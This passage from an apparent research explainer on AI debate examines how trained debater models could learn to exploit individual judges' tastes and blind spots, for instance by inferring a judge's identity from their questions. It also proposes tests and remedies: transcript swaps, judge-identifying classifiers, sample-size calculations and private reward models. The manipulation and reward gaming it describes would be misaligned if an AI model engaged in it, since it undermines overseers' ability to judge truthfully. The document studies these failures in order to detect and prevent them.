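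The third judge had probably picked up some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses by copying its reasoning, so the same trick fooled both. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative-writing section of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. On a section with harder requests and a stronger opponent, the figure was 39%. Policies trained from two other models did less well on the benchmark, so how well the trick worked on other judges depended partly on which policy had learned it.

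Something similar could happen with people. If debate judges all learn the job from the same instructor, they may share the instructor's blind spots, and held-out judges from the same course would share them too. But differences between language models are a poor guide to differences between people, because models from one family share training data and methods, while two people may have little in common beyond their instructions.

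### Human judges who kept coming back

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the human-judged debates that later supplied some of the verdicts for Arnesen and colleagues' judge. They recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Between February and August 2023, they collected 413 sessions about short stories that the judge had not read. Two people debated in 154 of these. The rest had either a single human consultant or GPT-4 as the debaters or consultant.

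Only 19 people took part, so the same judges returned often, but a given debater rarely met a given judge. The 154 human debates involved 308 meetings between a debater and a judge, and 19 people can form 342 such pairings, so each pairing would have occurred about once if everyone had taken part equally. The two most accurate judges heard an average of 18 debates each, enough to meet every other participant about twice. A debater couldn't learn much about a judge's tastes from one or two debates, whereas a model in training might face the same judge thousands of times.

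Participants couldn't see who the others were until the debate had ended and they had filled in a feedback form. A debater could then match a judge's comments to a name, but would have had to recognise the judge's writing to use this knowledge in a later debate.

In each turn of a debate, the judge could write up to 750 characters of questions, explain how they understood the debate so far, and tell the debaters what they still had to show. The judge also stated how likely each answer was to be right, and the debaters could see these probabilities. Even a debater who had never met the judge could therefore learn which arguments were working and what the judge wanted next. This feedback is useful for getting at the truth because it lets the honest side address the judge's actual doubts, but it helps the dishonest side in the same way.

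The judges picked the correct answer in 84% of the human debates, compared with 74% when a single human consultant argued for one side. Michael and colleagues also examined the roughly 24 human debates in which the judge was wrong. They attributed about two of these mistakes (8%) to rhetoric or style. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. This is closer to targeting the individual judge, but most readers of a story may share the same false intuition.

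Individual judges seem to have differed in skill. The two most accurate were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is luck. A judge who is right 84% of the time has a 25% chance of getting eight debates in a row right, which is about how many each would have judged if they had split the work equally.

The judges also developed a shared habit of deciding against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to punish lies heavily. Judges who work together for months may become more alike in this way. A debater would then gain less from telling them apart and more from learning what they like as a group.

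Michael and colleagues didn't train any models, but they propose teaching an AI judge from human verdicts, training debaters against it and regularly correcting it with new verdicts. Kenton and colleagues propose that people design the rules of debate and audit the results without evaluating each output. Under either plan, neither Ana nor Dev would reward the debaters directly. But Michael and colleagues also want judges to be able to question the debaters. If the AI judge sees those questions, the incentive to target individual judges could return, as it does with a pooled reward model that sees judges' comments.

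These training runs did not test the main question, whether debaters learn to target individual judges. None rewarded debaters with live human verdicts, and none gave a debater different rewards depending on which of several judges was present. Zhou's panel had three judges, but they produced one combined decision, so the policy couldn't earn more by pleasing one judge at another's expense. The runs also didn't check whether a trained debater would argue differently before Ana than before Dev.

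## How could targeting of individual judges be measured and reduced?

A developer could look for targeting by showing one judge's debates to other people. If a debater tailored its case to one judge, Ana, it should lose some of its advantage when another judge, Dev, reads the same debate. No published study appears to have run this test on a trained debater, and the win rates in this example are invented.

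### Three judges for every debate

The trained debater needs a fixed opponent, because two copies of the same model each win half their debates no matter how much they have learned. Kenton and colleagues faced this problem when measuring how long their players kept improving. They matched each player against versions of the other from earlier and later in training, and saw clear progress from the critic for about the first 25% of training and from the solver for about the first 40%.

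A frozen copy of the debater from before training is a convenient opponent for a targeting test. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each side should argue both answers to every question, as the debaters did in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). The untrained debater then wins 50% of the time against this copy by construction.

Ana judges a live debate. Dev, who is also in the training pool, reads the transcript and gives his own verdict, and so does Finn, a held-out judge. The developer repeats this for every judge in the pool. Suppose the results look like this:

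| Who decides | Debater wins | Difference from the next row | Likely cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge it argued to | 75% | 15 points | Individual targeting |
| Another judge from the pool | 60% | 5 points | Pool-level overfitting |
| A held-out judge | 55% | 5 points | Real skill or shared bias |
| Any judge, untrained debater | 50% | | |

Every judge in the pool should read debates argued to each of the other judges. If Dev likes everything this debater writes, that raises the values in the first two rows equally, so the gap between them doesn't change.

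The 15 points do not measure how much the debater gains from targeting. In the earlier example of judges with opposite tastes, a debater that recognised both judges won 80% of the time with the intended judge and would have won 30% with the other. The gap was 50 points, but recognising the judges had raised the debater's win rate by only 25 points.

Researchers can explain the last 5 points only by using questions with known answers. Suppose that when two untrained copies argue, the side with the right answer wins 70% of the time. After training, the debater might win 80% of debates when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, or it might win 70% when right and 40% when wrong. Both average 55%. But the judges' accuracy rises from 70% to 75% in the first case and falls to 65% in the second, because there the debater has only become better at defending wrong answers.

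Researchers have already tried simpler swaps with model judges. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) gave the same 20 transcripts to three model judges. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven judges each ran a tournament between the same four debaters. Six judges ranked the debaters identically, and the weakest judge couldn't tell the debaters apart. Those debaters hadn't trained against any of the judges, so there was no reason to expect targeting.

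### How many verdicts would it take?

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses it for comparing language models, and *evalci* (2026), a software library, calculates the sample size from a normal approximation for two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of verdicts in each condition, and p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. Detecting a difference between win rates of 75% and 60% takes about 150 verdicts per condition. With four judges, each would judge about 38 live debates and 38 transcripts. Detecting a difference between 60% and 55% takes about 1,500 verdicts per condition.

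Many human evaluations are much smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that common designs, such as three workers rating 100 items, are typically too small to detect the differences researchers care about. With 100 verdicts per condition, a developer would have a 63% chance of detecting the 15-point gap and about an 11% chance of detecting the 5-point one.

Using the same transcripts in every condition slightly reduces the number needed. If two judges' verdicts on a transcript had a correlation of 0.3, about 105 transcripts would be enough to detect the 15-point gap.

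Repeated verdicts from the same people make the test harder, because one person's verdicts resemble each other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of verdicts per judge and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same judge. The developer needs to multiply the sample size by the value of this expression. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gave each judge a separate level of skill. The differences in skill they found in human debates imply that ρ is about 0.02 for whether a verdict is correct. It could be higher for whether a verdict favours a particular debater.

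Even a correlation of 0.02 between verdicts from the same judge matters. If ten held-out judges give 150 verdicts each, the design effect is about 4, so their 1,500 verdicts are worth only about 380 independent ones. More verdicts from the same ten judges could never raise that above 10/0.02 = 500. Sixty judges with 50 verdicts each would be enough. Having sixty judges would also help because the usual corrections for clustering are unreliable with fewer than about 50 clusters, as *GYROval* describes. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

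This matters mostly for the comparison with outsiders. In a test of whether a debater targets four particular people, those four are the whole population, and each of them appears on both sides of the comparison.

### The trouble with judges' comments

Suppose Ana asks about a drug's side effects during the debate, and the trained debater answers better than its opponent. Dev, who would have asked about the price, reads the transcript and finds nothing about it, so he is less impressed than Ana was. This would produce a gap even if the debater had only answered an honest question well.

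Dropping the judges' comments isn't a good solution. Michael and colleagues tried debates without judge interaction in their pilots. Nobody cleared up the judges' basic confusions, and debaters kept repeating points because they couldn't tell whether they had settled them. Dropping the comments could also hide targeting. If the debater recognises Ana by her questions, it can't recognise her when she is silent, so a debater that targeted her in training would pass the test. Deleting her comments after the debate would let the debater recognise her, but Dev would then read replies to questions he can't see.

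Questions with known answers also help identify the cause of a gap. A debater that resolves Ana's real doubts should gain most when it defends the right answer, whereas appealing to her liking for statistics can help it on either side. If a 15-point gap is just as large when the debater is wrong, it would be hard to explain by the debater resolving her doubts.

The developer could also change the clue directly. In some debates, Ana would judge as usual, but the debaters would see an opening question that Dev had asked in an earlier debate on the same topic. If the debater then told more stories and won less often with Ana, it must have been using the question to choose its style.

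### Why a held-out judge isn't enough

A simpler test would be to run new debates in front of Finn and see whether the debater still does well, but this can miss targeting.

If the debater has memorised what works on Ana and Dev, it can't use that on Finn, so it argues normally and wins 55% of the time. That looks like a modest, honest improvement. A developer who compared this with its 75% win rate in training would see a problem, but couldn't tell how much of the 20-point drop came from targeting and how much from pool-level overfitting.

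If the debater has instead learned to read any judge from their comments, it may also win 75% of the time with Finn, the held-out judge. Because this matches its win rate with the training judges, the debater would appear to have learned a general skill. The developer would discover the targeting only by showing Finn's debates to another outsider. Held-out judges are therefore more useful for reading debates held for other judges than for judging new debates of their own.

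### Can a classifier name the judge?

The developer can run a second test without collecting new verdicts. They train a classifier to predict which judge was present using only the debater's arguments, much as Geva and colleagues trained one to identify the writer of a question. For comparison, they train a second classifier using only the debate question. If four judges each hear the same number of debates, random guessing is right 25% of the time.

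If Ana hears all the medical debates, both classifiers will recognise her from the subject, so only higher accuracy from the classifier that sees the arguments would suggest that the debater adapts to its judge. If judges are assigned at random, a classifier can't identify them from the question. Confirming that the arguments raise accuracy from 25% to 35% would then take about 160 debates that the classifier hadn't trained on. Averaging several debates with the same judge should make a faint pattern easier to find, as it did when Chen and colleagues identified people from their explanations.

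All the debates should come from one frozen version of the debater. Otherwise, if Ana did most of her judging early in training, the classifier could identify her by recognising the early debater's style. The developer should also run the same test on the untrained debater to see whether training has made the judge easier to identify, since any debater that repeats a judge's question in its reply reveals who the judge is.

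A positive result would show that the arguments vary with the judge, but not that the variation wins debates or makes verdicts less accurate, since a debater might just use shorter words with someone who asks for plain language. The transcript swap measures the effect on win rates, and questions with known answers measure the effect on accuracy. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a better classifier might detect variation that this one missed.

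### Reducing the targeting

Banning the tactic is unlikely to work. Word limits stopped critics from winning by length, but nobody can ban statistics from a debate. The remedies below instead change who judges or how their verdicts are converted into a reward.

| Remedy | What it removes from the reward | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test judges | Nothing, but it helps detect overfitting | Every part of the score |
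| Rotating judges, with a cap on debates each | Much of the chance to learn one judge's idiosyncrasy | Shared bias, and tastes that a judge's comments reveal |
| Random assignment to topics | The link between topic and idiosyncrasy | Shared bias, and other clues to the judge |
| Rewarding only what judges have in common | Most idiosyncrasy | Shared bias, and quirks that survive averaging |
| Several judges per debate | Part of idiosyncrasy and noise | Shared bias |

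Testing a model with judges who did not help train it is the cheapest of these methods. InstructGPT's held-out labelers came from the same vendors as its training labelers, so recruiting judges elsewhere would make the test more demanding.

**Rotation and caps.** Capping each judge at 40 debates would hide weak tastes from a debater but not strong ones. By the earlier estimates, a debater needs about 160 verdicts from one judge before a style with a 10-point advantage is probably ahead, but only about six if the advantage is 50 points. With that cap, collecting 10,000 verdicts would also take 250 judges. Rotating judges would not hinder a debater that can infer a new judge's tastes from a question or two.

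Privacy research offers a stricter cap on how much any one person can affect a reward model. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) sets this cap using differential privacy. If one person changed all their labels, the probability of any particular result could grow by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance. A smaller ε gives a stricter limit.

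One way to limit each person's influence is to average the updates from their labels, so a prolific labeler counts no more than anyone else. The method then leaves out people whose average is far from the others' and adds random noise. In one experiment, 1,800 people each contributed 50 comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the trained model's summaries against those of a model that had not been through RLHF. With ε = 8, the trained model won 63% of the time. With ε = 3, which limits each person's influence more strictly, it won only 39%, so RLHF had made it worse.

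The method works better when each person contributes fewer labels. At ε = 3, the noise it added was about three times as large with 50 labels per person as with five. The error of any such method also has a proven lower bound. For a fixed total number of labels, the part of this bound due to privacy grows with the square root of the number per person. That part would be ten times as large for four judges with 2,500 verdicts each as for 400 judges with 25 each. This kind of protection is therefore least practical for small pools of judges, which need it most. The experiments tested the method on generating film reviews with a given sentiment and summarising Reddit posts, but not on debate.

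Assigning debates to judges at random costs almost nothing, but it wastes expertise. If Ana is a nurse, the developer presumably wants her on the medical debates. As a compromise, the developer could assign each debate at random among several qualified people, so that the topic identifies a group rather than one person. Judges also shouldn't choose which debates to skip, because their choices make the topic a clue to who is judging. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labelers to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise, which is sensible but creates this problem. No experiment has measured how much random assignment would reduce targeting.

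**Rewarding the common part.** A reward model can split each judge's score in two:

score_j(x) = common(x) + deviation_j(x)

The developer fits the common part and the individual deviations using the judges' identities, then rewards the debater using only the common part. The most accurate method in Dong and colleagues' comparison had this structure, but they used it to serve individual tastes, not to remove them. To estimate the deviations well, the developer needs different judges to assess the same or similar debates. The common part must also not depend on the judges' comments, or it will reward statistics whenever a judge asks for numbers. With only four judges, the common part still keeps about half of one person's typical quirk, by the earlier calculation.

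The closest tested method is the reliability weighting of Huang and colleagues, which improved most of the chatbots they trained. It also declared many more comparisons to be ties and dropped them. The share of ties rose from 12% under ordinary voting to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2. Removing the comparisons that MultiPref's annotators were least confident about gave a smaller improvement, so the reliability estimates added some benefit. But the study did not check whether any of the chatbots treated annotators differently.

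Having several judges vote on each debate can reduce targeting. If Ana and Dev both vote, an argument that relies on statistics can win over one and lose the other. Averaging the votes of three independent judges also reduces the typical effect of personal quirks to about 58% of what it is with one judge, but it costs three times as much.

Real judges are not independent, though. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges gave only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the same formula even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate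 their shared errors.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives how often a whole panel makes the same mistake. In a debate with two sides, judges who are wrong must all pick the same wrong side, and his formula becomes

P(all M judges wrong) = Π ( (1 − a)k + i ) / (k + i), with k = 1/ρ − 1

where a is the judges' average accuracy, ρ is now the correlation between different judges' errors, and the product runs over i from 0 to M − 1. Suppose three judges are each right 84% of the time, like those in Michael and colleagues' human debates. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in 0.4% of debates. With a correlation of 0.2, which is about what the ten model judges had, it would be 2.3%. No vote among the three can reveal these cases. People's errors may be more or less correlated than models' errors.

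A panel also gives the debater several people to target. If both Ana and Dev ask questions, the debater can write one paragraph of statistics for one of them and a story for the other. Developers could avoid this by separating questioning from judging, so that Ana asks the questions and a randomly chosen colleague, who has said nothing, reads the transcript and decides. The debater then learns nothing about who will decide, so the information bound on its gain from targeting falls to zero. It can still overfit to the pool of judges, and the colleague can't ask about their own doubts. No published debate experiment appears to have tried this.

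### The case for a small pool

Several of these remedies need more judges, but there are good reasons to employ few. OpenAI kept InstructGPT's team of contractors small to allow "high-bandwidth communication", according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors got an introduction to the project and could ask questions in a shared chat room. A developer can't easily keep up that kind of contact with 250 people who each judge 40 debates and then leave.

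Debate judges may need the training even more. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates in which the judge was wrong and found that the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest side in 38% of them, ended the debate after one round in 25% and misread the question in 17%. (A debate could fall into more than one category.) Practice could reduce these mistakes, and the team held regular sessions to discuss debates that had gone wrong, but a large rotating pool of judges would always contain many beginners.

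Nobody has compared small and large pools of judges directly, and InstructGPT's unscreened held-out labelers agreed with each other slightly more often than the trained team did. Close contact with researchers can also give judges a shared bias toward the researchers' preferences, since the researchers write the instructions and settle the difficult cases. A reasonable compromise would be to use a small trained team for most of the judging and a larger group of outsiders for regular transcript swaps. Detecting the 15-point gap in the example takes only about 150 verdicts per condition, so a developer could repeat that part of the test several times during training.

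### When the odd one out is right

Reducing each judge's influence also removes good judgment that the others lack. If Ana is the only nurse in the pool and rejects an argument because it gets a dose wrong, her verdict will look like a deviation from the group. A reward model that keeps only what the judges have in common would teach debaters that the error doesn't matter.

The same applies to values. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper warns that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target when people disagree. It suggests giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. Some remedies instead give dissenting judgments less weight. The privacy method of Zhang and colleagues discards anyone whose average update isn't close to those of at least half the other people in the batch. Huang and colleagues' extra ties may include comparisons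 on which annotators had good reasons to disagree.

Before removing a judge's deviations from the majority, developers can check some of them using questions with known answers. If the judge is right more often than the majority when they disagree on a topic, developers can keep that judge's influence on that topic. Questions of value have no known answers to check against, so someone has to decide whose disagreement counts. Separating the person who asks from the person who decides avoids part of this problem, because each judge still votes as they see fit and the debater only loses the ability to anticipate the vote.
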